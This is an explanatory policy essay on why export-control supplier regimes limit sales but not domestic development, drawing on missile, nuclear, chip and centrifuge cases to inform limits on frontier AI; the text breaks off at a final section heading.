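# Why Export-Control Clubs Cannot Stop Countries Building Technology at Home, and What That Means for Limits on Frontier AI

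## What supplier regimes restrict and what they leave free

Export controls are national rules that require companies to get their government's permission before exporting certain goods, materials or designs. Since the 1970s, informal groups of governments called supplier regimes have agreed on common rules for exporting sensitive goods and technology, so that a buyer refused by one country cannot simply order from another.

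Supplier regimes restrict what sellers may transfer across borders, but not what a state designs and builds on its own territory. People easily confuse limits on transfers with limits on development, since both aim to keep dangerous technology to fewer states and refusing a sale often does slow the buyer down. But a government that has agreed not to sell long-range missiles has not agreed to stop building them, and a government to which nobody will sell a missile is still free to design one. The same distinction now matters for artificial intelligence. Since 2018 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, as Bromley and Maletta recount in a 2026 backgrounder for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Limits on who may buy chips do not restrict what anyone, including the seller, trains with the chips they have.

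### The four regimes

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the oldest of these regimes. According to *Guidelines for nuclear transfers, the Nuclear Suppliers' Group* (2010), it first met in February 1975 so that the main sellers of nuclear plants could agree on export limits to supplement the existing treaty rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Fifteen countries backed its first public guidelines, and by 2016 the group had 48 members, including Russia and China.

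The Australia Group deals with chemical and biological weapons. It was formed in 1985, after a United Nations investigation into chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war showed that the ingredients and equipment had come from several western states (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). It has 42 member states plus the European Union, and is the only one of the four regimes that does not include Russia.

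The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers rockets, cruise missiles and drones that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The G7 countries founded it in 1987 after secret negotiations that began in 1983, according to *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022). It now has 35 members, called Partners.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers most of what remains, namely conventional arms and "dual-use" goods (civilian products with military applications). Its members share information about what they sell and refuse to sell, with the stated aim of preventing "destabilising accumulations" of weapons.

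None of the four regimes is a treaty. Their guidelines are political commitments that have legal force only through each member's own export laws. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 legally requires all states to run effective export controls, but it left the regimes themselves informal. All four work by consensus, so any member can block a change.

### What the missile regime's text covers

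The MTCR shows the distinction most clearly because its documents are short and its members have explained them in public. Its Guidelines apply to transfers "to any destination beyond the Government's jurisdiction or control". An annex sorts the controlled items into two categories. Category I covers complete systems able to carry 500 kg or more at least 300 km, their main subsystems (such as engines and rocket stages), and the factories designed to produce them. Category II covers less capable systems and many dual-use parts and materials.

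Under the MTCR Guidelines, there is a strong presumption that governments will refuse Category I exports, whatever their purpose. Exceptions are rare and require binding assurances from the recipient government. Category II exports need a licence, but governments have more discretion over them. According to the MTCR's list of frequently asked questions, the only activity the Guidelines prohibit absolutely is the export of Category I production facilities, which governments will not authorise "until further notice". Partners remain free to build as many of these facilities as they like at home.

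According to the same list of questions, MTCR membership does not entitle a state to buy technology from other members, and the Guidelines treat exports to members and non-members alike. The MTCR has no regime-wide provisions on compliance or verification, and the governments concerned discuss any doubts with each other. A Partner is supposed to consult before selling something another Partner has refused to sell, but it makes the final decision itself. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021) notes that no member can veto another's exports and that the regime has no penalties, although American law does impose sanctions on some sellers.

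The MTCR Guidelines are "not designed to impede national space programs", or international cooperation in them, as long as such programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Read strictly, that condition would exclude nearly every launcher programme, because the MTCR itself describes the technology of a satellite launcher as "virtually identical" to that of a ballistic missile. Even then, the only consequence is that Partners will be careful about what they sell to the programme. No Partner has undertaken to end a launcher programme, whether its own or another country's.

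The Guidelines come closest to restricting home development (design and production inside a state's own borders, sometimes with foreign parts or knowledge) with a condition on sales. If an item could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the receiving government must give an assurance that nobody will modify or copy it without the seller's consent. This assurance does not cover a missile that the buyer's engineers design themselves, or bind a state that never bought anything.

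### The same boundary in the other three

Of the four regimes, the Nuclear Suppliers Group places the most far-reaching conditions on other countries. In its founding text, *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978), circulated for the suppliers by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), each government declares how it will act "when considering the export of nuclear material, equipment or technology". But the conditions on a sale also cover what the buyer does afterwards. A country that bought a plant for enrichment (raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium, for reactor fuel or, at high levels, for weapons) had to accept IAEA safeguards (inspections and accounting) on any plant of the same type that it built itself during an agreed period. It also had to agree not to enrich above 20% in the supplied plant, or in any plant based on the supplied technology, without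 the seller's consent.

The suppliers later widened the conditions. Under the version in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), a state without nuclear weapons can normally buy listed items only if it has put all its peaceful nuclear material, present and future, under safeguards. For enrichment equipment, sellers should also withhold the underlying design and manufacturing know-how as far as practicable, and supply it under conditions that prevent the buyer from copying the plant.

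These limits on domestic activity show that an informal group of sellers can attach conditions to a sale that govern what the buyer does at home. But a state that buys nothing on the list promises the suppliers nothing, and the guidelines place no matching limit on the suppliers' own enrichment plants. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's separate *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* include a clause similar to the missile regime's space clause, stating that they are "not designed to impede international cooperation" that does not contribute to nuclear explosives or to nuclear activities outside safeguards.

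The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) follow the MTCR's wording closely. They cover transfers beyond a government's national jurisdiction, disclaim any intention to impede legitimate trade, and leave each decision to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgment". They list "the capabilities and objectives of the chemical and biological activities of the recipient state" among the factors a licensing officer should weigh. A suspicious domestic programme is therefore a reason to refuse a sale, but the guidelines do not restrict the programme itself.

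The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996) is also evidently meant to hinder home development in other countries by withholding inputs, but it sets no limit on members' own. Members undertake to review their control lists with an eye to technologies "critical for indigenous military capabilities". France, Russia and Ukraine added a footnote describing the dual-use list as a reference list of goods that could contribute to indigenous development of conventional weapons. The document states that the arrangement will not interfere with any state's right to acquire legitimate means of self-defence. Even on exports, one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. If a member approves a sale of a more sensitive item that another has refused in the past three years, it must notify the rest within 60 days.

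| Regime | Duty on exports | Duty on home production | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Sell listed items only on conditions, chiefly IAEA safeguards; restraint on enrichment technology | None on suppliers; buyers accept conditions on supplied and derived plants | IAEA inspects buyers; suppliers consult one another |
| Australia Group | License listed items; refuse if the government sees a weapons purpose or a significant risk of diversion | None in the guidelines | Exchange of information |
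| MTCR | License listed items; presume refusal for Category I; never export Category I factories | None | No regime-wide provisions; bilateral consultation |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | License listed items; report refusals | None | Exchange of notifications, in confidence |

### Treaties that reach inside a country

Governments have written treaties that restrict development itself. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every party other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) agrees not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and accepts IAEA safeguards to verify this. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 go further, forbidding all parties, including the great powers, to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons they cover.

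The chemical convention has an international inspectorate but the biological one does not, so a ban on development can be as hard to check as any export guideline. The NPT bans the weapon but allows enrichment for peaceful purposes, so a state can come very close to a bomb without breaking the rule on manufacture. Still, a party to one of these treaties that builds the banned weapon at home, with its own people and parts, breaks a legal obligation, while a member of a supplier regime that does the same does not breach the regime's guidelines.

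Two of the four regimes build on these treaties. The nuclear suppliers will sell enrichment technology only to an NPT party in full compliance with the treaty. The Australia Group expects its members to be parties in good standing to the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, according to criteria reproduced by the WTO. Its members have described their export controls as a way to carry out their legal duty under both conventions not to help anyone else make such weapons. In these two fields, the treaties restrict development and the regimes restrict exports.

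Brockmann and colleagues note that missiles, unlike nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, have no non-proliferation or prohibition treaty to complement export controls. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The political side of missiles* points out that binding agreements such as SALT I, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and New START did contain strict rules on missiles. But those agreements covered only Washington's and Moscow's own arsenals. The rest of the world has the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary initiative that MTCR members launched in 2002 and that had 143 subscribing states by 2021. It calls on states to show restraint in their own ballistic missile programmes, to cut existing arsenals if possible and to announce launches in advance, but it sets no ceiling on what they may build.

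Conventional arms are in a similar position. Treaties ban the production of a few types, such as anti-personnel mines, but no general treaty stops a state from making tanks or aircraft, and the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 regulates only trade. No treaty limits who may make advanced semiconductors, and the supplier regimes have had trouble agreeing even on export controls for them. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement discussed new semiconductor controls, but since its invasion of Ukraine, Russia has used its veto there to block additions to the control lists. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a growing number of states have responded by adopting the blocked controls nationally.

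### Why the clubs stop at the border

The division of labour just described is part of the explanation. The nuclear suppliers did not need to forbid the manufacture of bombs in 1975, because the NPT already did. That reason cannot explain the missile regime or the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose founders had no such treaty and still wrote rules only about sales.

In the 1978 letters that accompanied the first nuclear guidelines, government after government said they needed to act together to remove safeguards "from the field of commercial competition". A seller that insists on inspections when its rivals do not will lose the contract. If every seller insists, nobody loses it to a laxer competitor, and the burden moves to the buyer. An agreement about selling solves this problem because it is a problem among sellers. The Australia Group's founders faced a similar and embarrassing problem, since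 their own industries were among the suppliers to the Iran–Iraq war.

The remaining reason is that the members already had the technology and meant to keep it. This is an inference, since the founding documents do not state it. Three of the seven founders of the MTCR, the United States, Britain and France, had nuclear-armed ballistic missiles in service in 1987. A common rule against building such missiles would have required these three either to disarm or to state openly in writing that the rule bound only others. A common rule against selling them cost some export income but left their own arsenals intact. Membership still follows this pattern. The Australia Group asks applicants to be makers, exporters or transshippers of the items it controls, and the Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* notes that the MTCR includes many of the most important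 possessors and producers of missiles. Critics in developing countries have long called the MTCR a cartel for this reason.

If the inference is right, members should become less willing to follow the rules when the rules begin to hurt their interests, and this has clearly happened at least once. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would reinterpret the Category I controls for drones flying slower than 800 km per hour, which lifted the strictest limits on exporting its own Predator and Reaper. One case proves little about motives, but it shows how much freedom the phrase about sovereign judgement leaves members, even on sales.

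### India inside the missile regime

India illustrates the distinction because it has been both a target and a member of the MTCR. For decades, the regime's members treated India as a state whose access to technology the controls were meant to limit, and the controls hindered a Russian sale of cryogenic rocket-engine technology to its space agency. Chaurasiya (2024) traces the long diplomatic effort that led to India's membership. India pledged in 2008 to follow the MTCR's export guidelines and formally applied in June 2015. Italy blocked consensus that October, but India became the thirty-fifth member on 27 June 2016.

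Joining the Missile Technology Control Regime barely changed India's legal and political position on building missiles. India had already adopted the export rules eight years earlier. Some earlier applicants had given up missiles to get in, but American policy required this, not the regime's Guidelines, and India gave up none. A minister in India's Ministry of External Affairs told parliament that membership was expected to ease access to high technology for the space programme, though the regime's rules do not guarantee this. DW's *India joins missile export control regime* (2016) reported that observers saw the accession as "further legitimizing" the missile programme.

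India has continued its missile programme. NDTV Profit's *India Successfully Test-Launches Short-Range Ballistic Missile 'Agni-1'* (2026) lists a first flight of the Agni-5 with several independently targeted warheads in March 2024, a further trial in August 2025 and a multiple-warhead flight in May 2026. The shorter-range Agni-1 to Agni-4 are already in service with ranges of 700 to 3,500 km, according to ETV Bharat's *India Successfully Test-Launches Agni-1 Ballistic Missile* (2026), well above the 300 km at which the MTCR's Category I begins. The armed forces fired an Agni-4 again on 6 August 2026, as ETV Bharat's *India Successfully Test Fires Agni-4 Medium Range Ballistic Missile* (2026) reported. None of this breaches the MTCR Guidelines or the NPT, which India never signed. India subscribes to the Hague Code, but the Code calls only for restraint.

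Members likewise objected to China's exports when it applied in 2004. China has its own long-range nuclear missiles, but the members were worried that Chinese entities were still passing sensitive technology to countries such as North Korea.

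## How refusing to sell leads a target to build at home

India kept building missiles while members of the missile regime were refusing it technology. Whether a refusal leads the buyer to build the technology itself depends on what else it can do, how long each alternative takes, and whether anyone at home can profit or get state funding by filling the gap.

### What a refused buyer can do

A refused buyer has four options: go without, buy from a supplier outside the controls, buy illicitly, or build at home. Targets often combine them, for example by building a machine at home around a few smuggled parts.

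Going without makes sense when the item was only a convenience, or when a worse substitute will do. Export figures don't show whether a buyer went without or found another seller. In June 2007 the United States began requiring licences for a list of civilian goods whenever the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were bound for military use in China. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, relative to comparable firms, Chinese firms that had imported these goods cut their purchases from America by 89.5% and their purchases from all foreign countries together by 55.4%. Other foreign sellers therefore filled only part of the gap, and the rest was some mixture of doing without and buying from Chinese producers.

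Foreign availability is the extent to which a buyer can get a denied item from a supplier outside the controls. Supplier regimes exist to close off these other sources. In 2007, American officials considered foreign availability but ranked it below military usefulness and the size of American exports.

Illicit purchase suits a buyer that needs a small quantity once, as a weapons programme may. A commercial industry needs regular deliveries, spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers, which smugglers can rarely supply.

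A target is more likely to build at home if it has a large home market, which lets a firm recover its costs, and engineers who have already done similar work. A government can make up for a small market by treating the technology as a priority. Even a country with a small economy may build an enrichment plant if its government wants a nuclear weapon badly enough not to care whether the plant pays for itself.

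### Delay, and why it shrinks

What a refusal buys the seller is delay, the extra time a target needs to reach a capability:

delay = time to build at home − time to buy

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country could buy a working plant and train its staff in 2 years, or develop one itself in 12. A refusal to sell would then delay it by 10 years. If a seller outside the controls could deliver in 3 years, the delay would fall to 1, because the target will take the fastest route still open. The difference between the time to build at home and the time to buy is therefore the longest delay a refusal can cause, unless the target gives up, which is the best result for the seller.

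The time to build tends to fall over the decades, while the time to buy, which consists of contracts, shipping and training, changes little. Once one country has shown that a design works, later builders can skip many of its dead ends. Precision machine tools that only a handful of countries used to make become ordinary commercial goods. Engineers study and work abroad, then go home. If these changes cut the building time in the example from 12 years to 6, the delay drops from 10 years to 4, even though the sellers have not relaxed their controls.

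China's patent record shows how far it has moved toward inventing at home. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), finds that American inventors contributed to about a third of the patents that Chinese applicants obtained through the main foreign and international offices between 2002 and 2012, and that their relative importance has declined since. Chinese applicants held 0.2% of the most-cited 1% of patents at those offices in 1998 and about 8% in 2020. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) measures how much Chinese invention depends on American research by linking 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million research papers through the technical phrases they share. If that dependence falls, Washington gains less time by restricting access to the research.

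Delay also works differently for fixed and moving goals. A first nuclear weapon is a fixed goal, so refusing to sell can no longer delay it once the target has one. With a moving goal such as advanced chips, a target that needs five years longer than ordinary buyers to reach each new generation will stay five years behind for as long as the sellers all keep refusing and the target does not get faster at building.

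### Refusing the product, refusing the tools

A country that cannot buy a product can still buy the machines to make it, unless sellers refuse to supply those too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm with foreign tools needs 5 years to learn to make the product, and that developing the tools would take 8. Refusing to sell only the product delays the target by 5 years, minus the time a purchase would have taken. Refusing to sell the tools as well delays it by up to 13 years, or somewhat less if the two efforts overlap. A refusal that covers only the product lets the target take the quicker route and also gives home producers customers who cannot buy elsewhere.

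Refusing to sell tools works only if other toolmakers refuse too. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, examines monthly exports of 32 semiconductor-related product types from 2017 to August 2024. The American controls on sales to China, introduced in four waves between 2020 and 2023, cut American chip exports there by 21%. Over the same period, other producing countries' exports of chip-making equipment to China rose by an average of 66.2%, about $11.45 billion above the earlier annual level. The European Union's equipment exports rose by 139% and Japan's by 65%. Only Taiwan's sales of chips and equipment fell.

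Bonnet and colleagues read this as China adjusting its purchases in case the restrictions tightened. That is plausible, and Japan and the Netherlands did introduce their own equipment controls during 2023. But China was already spending heavily on new chip factories, which would have needed foreign machines anyway. The method compares controlled products sold to China with other products and destinations, so it cannot separate the effect of the controls from a surge in Chinese demand for this kind of equipment. Industrial policy probably explains part of the 66.2%.

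### The protection effect

So far we have assumed that the time to build is fixed. But refusing to sell can shorten it, because keeping foreign products out of a market raises the reward for making them locally. This is the old argument for tariffs to protect "infant industries", except that under an export control the foreign government provides the protection.

In an invented example, a home market is worth 10 billion a year and producers earn a 20% margin. A local firm with 5% of the market earns 0.1 billion a year. If foreign governments bar their own companies from selling there and the local firm's share rises to 60%, it earns 1.2 billion. Developing the product costs a fixed 6 billion, which the firm would take 60 years to recover without the ban and 5 years with it. At 5% interest, 0.1 billion a year for ever is worth only 2 billion today, so no private lender would finance the project.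 An income of 1.2 billion a year would repay the loan in just under six years.

Changing the assumptions shows when the effect is strong and when it disappears:

| Invented case | Market per year | Local firm's share | Profit per year | Years to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign rivals present | 10 billion | 5% | 0.1 billion | 60 |
| Foreign rivals barred | 10 billion | 60% | 1.2 billion | 5 |
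| Rivals barred, half the buyers go without | 5 billion | 60% | 0.6 billion | 10 |
| Rivals barred, small country | 0.5 billion | 60% | 0.06 billion | 100 |
| Rivals barred from selling a specialised tool | 1 billion | 60% | 0.12 billion | 50 |
| Rivals present, state pays 5 of the 6 billion | 10 billion | 5% | 0.1 billion | 10 |

Firms in a small country have almost no market incentive to build a refused product, so the government has to pay if it wants one. Toolmakers are in a similar position even in a large country, because they sell to a few factories rather than millions of customers. This is a second reason refusing tools tends to hold a target back longer than refusing products.

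The example assumes that 6 billion is enough to make something buyers will accept. For the hardest technologies, the firm may be unable to raise enough money to do that. The example also assumes the refusal lasts. If the foreign sellers return after three years, the local firm has earned back only 3.6 billion and must compete with them while it still has 2.4 billion to recover. A refusal expected to be permanent should therefore encourage more building than an intermittent one.

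The last row of the table matters most for interpreting the evidence, because a state that pays most of the development cost can make the project viable even if no one refuses to sell. Someone who sees only the finished factory cannot tell whether refusal or state funding led to it.

### French cotton under Napoleon

The Napoleonic Wars of 1803 to 1815 created something close to an experiment on protection. They disrupted trade with Britain, then the leader in mechanised cotton spinning, much more in some parts of the French Empire than in others, for reasons unrelated to the local cotton trade. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) compares these regions and finds that those that became better shielded from British competition expanded their mechanised spinning capacity more than those that stayed exposed.

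Regions that had gained capacity in this way still had more mechanised spinning long after the war. They had higher industrial output per head up to the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later. The 2015 version of the paper (Juhász 2015) also reports higher labour productivity in their spinning firms, and the 2014 version (Juhász 2014) compares whole countries. As late as 1850, France and Belgium, both inside the empire during the wars, had larger cotton-spinning industries than Continental countries that had gone without protection.

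Comparing regions under the same government helps set aside policies that applied across the whole empire, but it is a poor measure of the empire's total gain, since a mill that opened in a shielded region might otherwise have opened in an exposed one. Comparing countries in 1850 helps to estimate that total, but France differed from its neighbours in many other ways. Modern refusals to sell also often remove a firm's inputs along with its rivals, and losing those inputs makes it harder to build at home.

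Juhász has warned against reading the result as advice. She thinks multinational firms now move technology and people around the globe far more easily, so countries may reach the frontier much faster than they could then (American Economic Association, 2017). This suggests that a modern target may need less protection than the French spinners did. She also thinks infant-industry arguments really work only for countries that are behind, but export-control targets usually are, so the argument of this section still applies to them.

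### When a government bars products

The American rule of 2007 allows a modern test because officials drafted a list of 77 product categories, then dropped 18 after a review and controlled the other 59. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese manufacturers that had imported from any of the 59 controlled categories with those that had imported only from the 18 that were dropped, before and after the rule, up to 2013.

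The firms that lost access raised their R&D spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, relative to the comparison group. Their patents in technologies close to the controlled goods rose by 65.1% and their patents on other subjects by 41.6%, so they were doing more than copying what they could no longer buy. Chinese suppliers of the same kinds of goods, the firms that the protection effect should help, filed 361% more patent applications in the controlled technologies, but this was an increase of only 0.07 applications per firm from a base of roughly 0.02.

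When Liu and colleagues tested their results in other ways, the results weakened but did not reverse. When they matched each affected firm to a very similar one, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Several of the patent results also lost statistical significance under a second method, probably because it discards much of the sample. The finding on suppliers relies on records of who supplied whom that begin in 2014, which Liu and colleagues projected back to 2000, so some of the "suppliers" may have entered the business because of the controls.

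American officials considered foreign availability when they shortened the list, so firms in the comparison group may have been buying goods that were easier to find elsewhere. The study's robustness checks cover state ownership, market concentration and trade policy, but not subsidies. Chinese officials could have read the American list and steered grants towards the goods on it, in which case the 49.1% includes the effect of those grants. The response came mainly from private firms, which is weak evidence against that explanation, though private firms receive subsidies too.

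More patents also do not necessarily mean a shorter delay. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

### When a government lists firms

Since 2018 the United States has relied heavily on the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that can receive American goods only under licence. The department usually presumes it will refuse a licence. The list now names more than a thousand Chinese entities. Most studies of it compare changes in listed firms with changes in similar unlisted firms over the same years.

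Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that listing reduced 149 firms' revenue by 58%, their number of employees by 33% and their assets by 36% on average. The firms' ability to cover their debts did not change measurably. But the sample includes only firms that kept reporting accounts for at least three years after listing, so it omits any firm that collapsed at once. Albertson and colleagues also could not see whether a listed firm had moved work to a new company under another name, and they did not measure innovation.

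Studies differ on whether placing a firm on the U.S. Entity List increases its innovation. Cao and colleagues identified 182 listed firms in a global patent database and estimated that listing cut a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, studied companies traded on Chinese stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that listing increased both patent applications and research spending. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that listing raised R&D intensity, the ratio of research spending to a firm's size, by 16.58% in the following year.

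Some of this disagreement arises because R&D intensity measures research spending relative to a firm's size, so it rises when the firm shrinks. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) compared matched firms from 2015 to 2022 and found no significant change in research spending but a significant fall in total assets. If a firm's size falls by a seventh and its research budget stays the same, its R&D intensity rises by about 17%. Huawei, which the United States listed in 2019, is the usual example of a company that responded by spending more. Its R&D budget rose by 59% in four years, from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, but it had risen by 70% in the three years before that.

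The fall in patents that Cao and colleagues found came entirely from firms that had earlier worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners filed no fewer patents, and some began patenting more often. The strongest innovators in each industry also lost less, except in patents filed abroad. So a listing seems to hurt a firm most when it ends a working relationship, and least when the firm already has the skills to carry on alone. This would help reconcile the result with the 2007 study, since losing a component affects a firm differently from losing a research partner. The result also agrees with the protection effect in one respect. Patents rose modestly in the fields that supply the sanctioned ones, as Liu and colleagues found among suppliers in 2007.

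The listing takes away the firm's American inputs but does not protect it from competition, because foreign rivals can still sell to everyone else in China. The Chinese companies that make those inputs should benefit instead, but a study of listed firms alone will miss them.

State subsidy is the hardest factor to account for when estimating how much a refusal to sell leads a target to build at home. Hayakawa and Yang found that firms facing the strictest licensing policy received more government money after listing, while firms under the milder case-by-case policy built up inventories. The estimate should include subsidies that Beijing paid because Washington refused to sell, but not those it would have paid anyway under programmes such as Made in China 2025. Firm-level comparisons cannot separate the two. They also miss any support that Beijing gave to a whole sector in response to the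 controls, because this helps the listed firms and the comparison firms alike. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* credits the controls with creating a more unified and urgent push for self-sufficiency, but it also describes national and provincial programmes running at the same time.

The tariff war overlapped with the listings and probably reduced patenting. *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese firms more exposed to American import tariffs filed fewer patents. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that Chinese applications at the American patent office fell by 9% to 40% in the restricted fields, and suggests that the shrinking American market had reduced firms' incentive to innovate. A drop in patents can therefore come from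 losing customers as well as from losing technology.

### What refusing costs the seller

A seller that refuses a sale also loses a customer. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, tracks American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers stopped selling to those customers, as Washington intended, but struggled to find new ones at home or in friendly countries. Their combined market value fell by $130 billion, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. In a summary on the bank's blog, Crosignani and colleagues called this collateral damage to the firms whose technology the government wants to protect.

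The Chinese customers found new suppliers, some Chinese and some from third countries. Albertson and colleagues, who cite this result, still find large and lasting losses of revenue among listed firms. Both findings can be true if the replacements were worse or more expensive than the American products. But each new order to a Chinese supplier pays for some of the learning that the protection effect depends on.

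The evidence so far does not suggest that lost sales reduce the seller's research. If they did, a refusal would slow the leader as well as the target, and the gap between them might not widen at all. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries. It found no substantial sign of harm to their research. Companies affected by the October 2022 controls even increased their R&D spending and patent filings by more than a comparable group did. But those companies were also best placed to profit from the boom in AI chips, which may have more than offset some loss of research caused by the controls.

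## Uranium enrichment built under supplier controls

Uranium enrichment is a strong test of whether refusing to sell can stop a country building something at home, because suppliers guard it more closely than almost any other technology, and a treaty and international inspectors back them up. About twenty countries have worked on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and most of those that succeeded did so without outside help.

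### Kemp's history of the centrifuge

Since the 1950s, American policy has been based on the assumption that only a few advanced industrial nations can make the equipment for producing nuclear weapons, and that all others must import it. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had advised the State Department, tested that assumption against the history of the centrifuge. He reviewed the records of 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, as he explained in MIT News' *3 Questions*. He also studied what people need in order to build a centrifuge.

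Kemp concluded that technology was a barrier at first, but that the barrier faded during the 1970s and 1980s. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". He thought many or most of today's developing countries could assemble the same resources.

The article's abstract gives twenty countries, not 21 programmes. Peter Jenkins, British ambassador to the IAEA from 2001 to 2006, wrote in his commentary on the article, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, that thirteen of the twenty built enrichment plants without outside help. These may not be the same as the fourteen that needed few resources, but both counts come to about two-thirds.

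Kemp's explanation is that countries have become more capable while the technology they need has stayed the same. A basic centrifuge of 1960s design is good enough to make weapons material, and ordinary industry has long since overtaken the tools needed to build one, so refusing to supply them now causes less delay. Kemp also argues that nearly all states could now build the basic machine without foreign assistance or any material that suppliers could control. If so, export controls could not stop them. Small centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect, so other governments may not learn of one in time to respond.

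Kemp's twenty cases support his historical claim better than his claim about nearly all states. Italy and Sweden were among the countries that developed centrifuges independently, and their success is little evidence that a country with no engineering industry could do the same. Kemp answers that the programmes needed so little that an industrial advantage hardly mattered. That answer depends on his estimate of what a minimal programme requires, which is based partly on declassified American and British government studies.

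The United States government received a similar warning early on. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a report by Union Carbide, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme. The company judged that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for weapons, but would need help from others with more experience to do it quickly. Union Carbide therefore expected that refusing help would delay the plant but not prevent it.

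Kemp would keep export controls, which he thinks still hold back the spread of high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. By Jenkins's account, he also accepts that controls make the work harder, because a country that cannot buy the machines has to develop them itself and spend time fixing their faults. But he wants governments to put more of their effort into addressing why states seek nuclear weapons. In his view, they should try to reduce the security threats that lead some states to seek the bomb and, where the motive is status, make leaders who seek it outcasts, as he thinks has happened with chemical weapons. He points out that most countries able to build a bomb have chosen not to, which he attributes to their economic and security ties and to the norm against nuclear weapons.

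### Hymans on why bomb projects fail

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans found that recent nuclear weapons projects took longer and failed more often than early ones, the opposite of what we would expect if building a bomb had become easier. He listed 17 projects in which a country's leaders had decided to pursue a bomb, leaving out countries that only explored the idea. He counted a project as a success if it produced a first working nuclear test or, in rare cases, put weapons into service without one, and as a failure if the state gave up.

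All seven projects launched before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten launched since then, three succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. Hymans counts Iran's project, which he dates from 1985, as undecided.

The 17-year average comes from just three countries: Pakistan took 18 years, South Africa 5 and North Korea 29. Three numbers that vary this much are weak evidence of a slowdown. The drop in the success rate is harder to dismiss, but Hymans counts a project as a failure whatever the reason it stopped. Syria counts as a failure even though an Israeli air strike hit its suspected reactor in 2007, and nobody knows whether its engineers would otherwise have succeeded.

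Hymans attributes the failures to management: in most early projects, leaders let scientists run their own work, but in many later ones, rulers overruled, divided or frightened their experts. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), he describes how Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium. Lack of money does not seem to be the cause, since the states that failed had higher average incomes when they started ($5,520 a head) than those that succeeded ($3,773). China was poor and in turmoil, but it tested a device nine years after starting because the general in charge protected his scientists from politics.

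Hymans also doubts that export bans and inspections caused the slowdown. He argues that they were weak until the early 1990s, well after the slowdown had begun. The IAEA and Western intelligence agencies did not know about Iraq's huge project until the 1991 Gulf War exposed it.

Much of the apparent conflict between Kemp and Hymans arises because they define success differently. Kemp counts a country as successful when it can make centrifuges suitable for producing weapons material, whereas Hymans requires a bomb. Sweden is therefore a success on Kemp's list, but Hymans leaves it out because it never launched a dedicated project by his definition. Enriched uranium is also only one part of a weapon, and many of Hymans's countries worked on plutonium too.

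Kemp and Hymans still disagree about how many governments can run a research programme. Kemp agrees that a state must know how to run one, and names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries whose institutions held them back. He expects weak institutions to stop only a small subset of future attempts, while Hymans thinks they will slow or defeat most developing countries. The record since 1970 fits Hymans's view better for bombs, but it cannot settle the question for building centrifuges, a smaller task that a badly governed country might well manage.

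### When foreign help slows a programme

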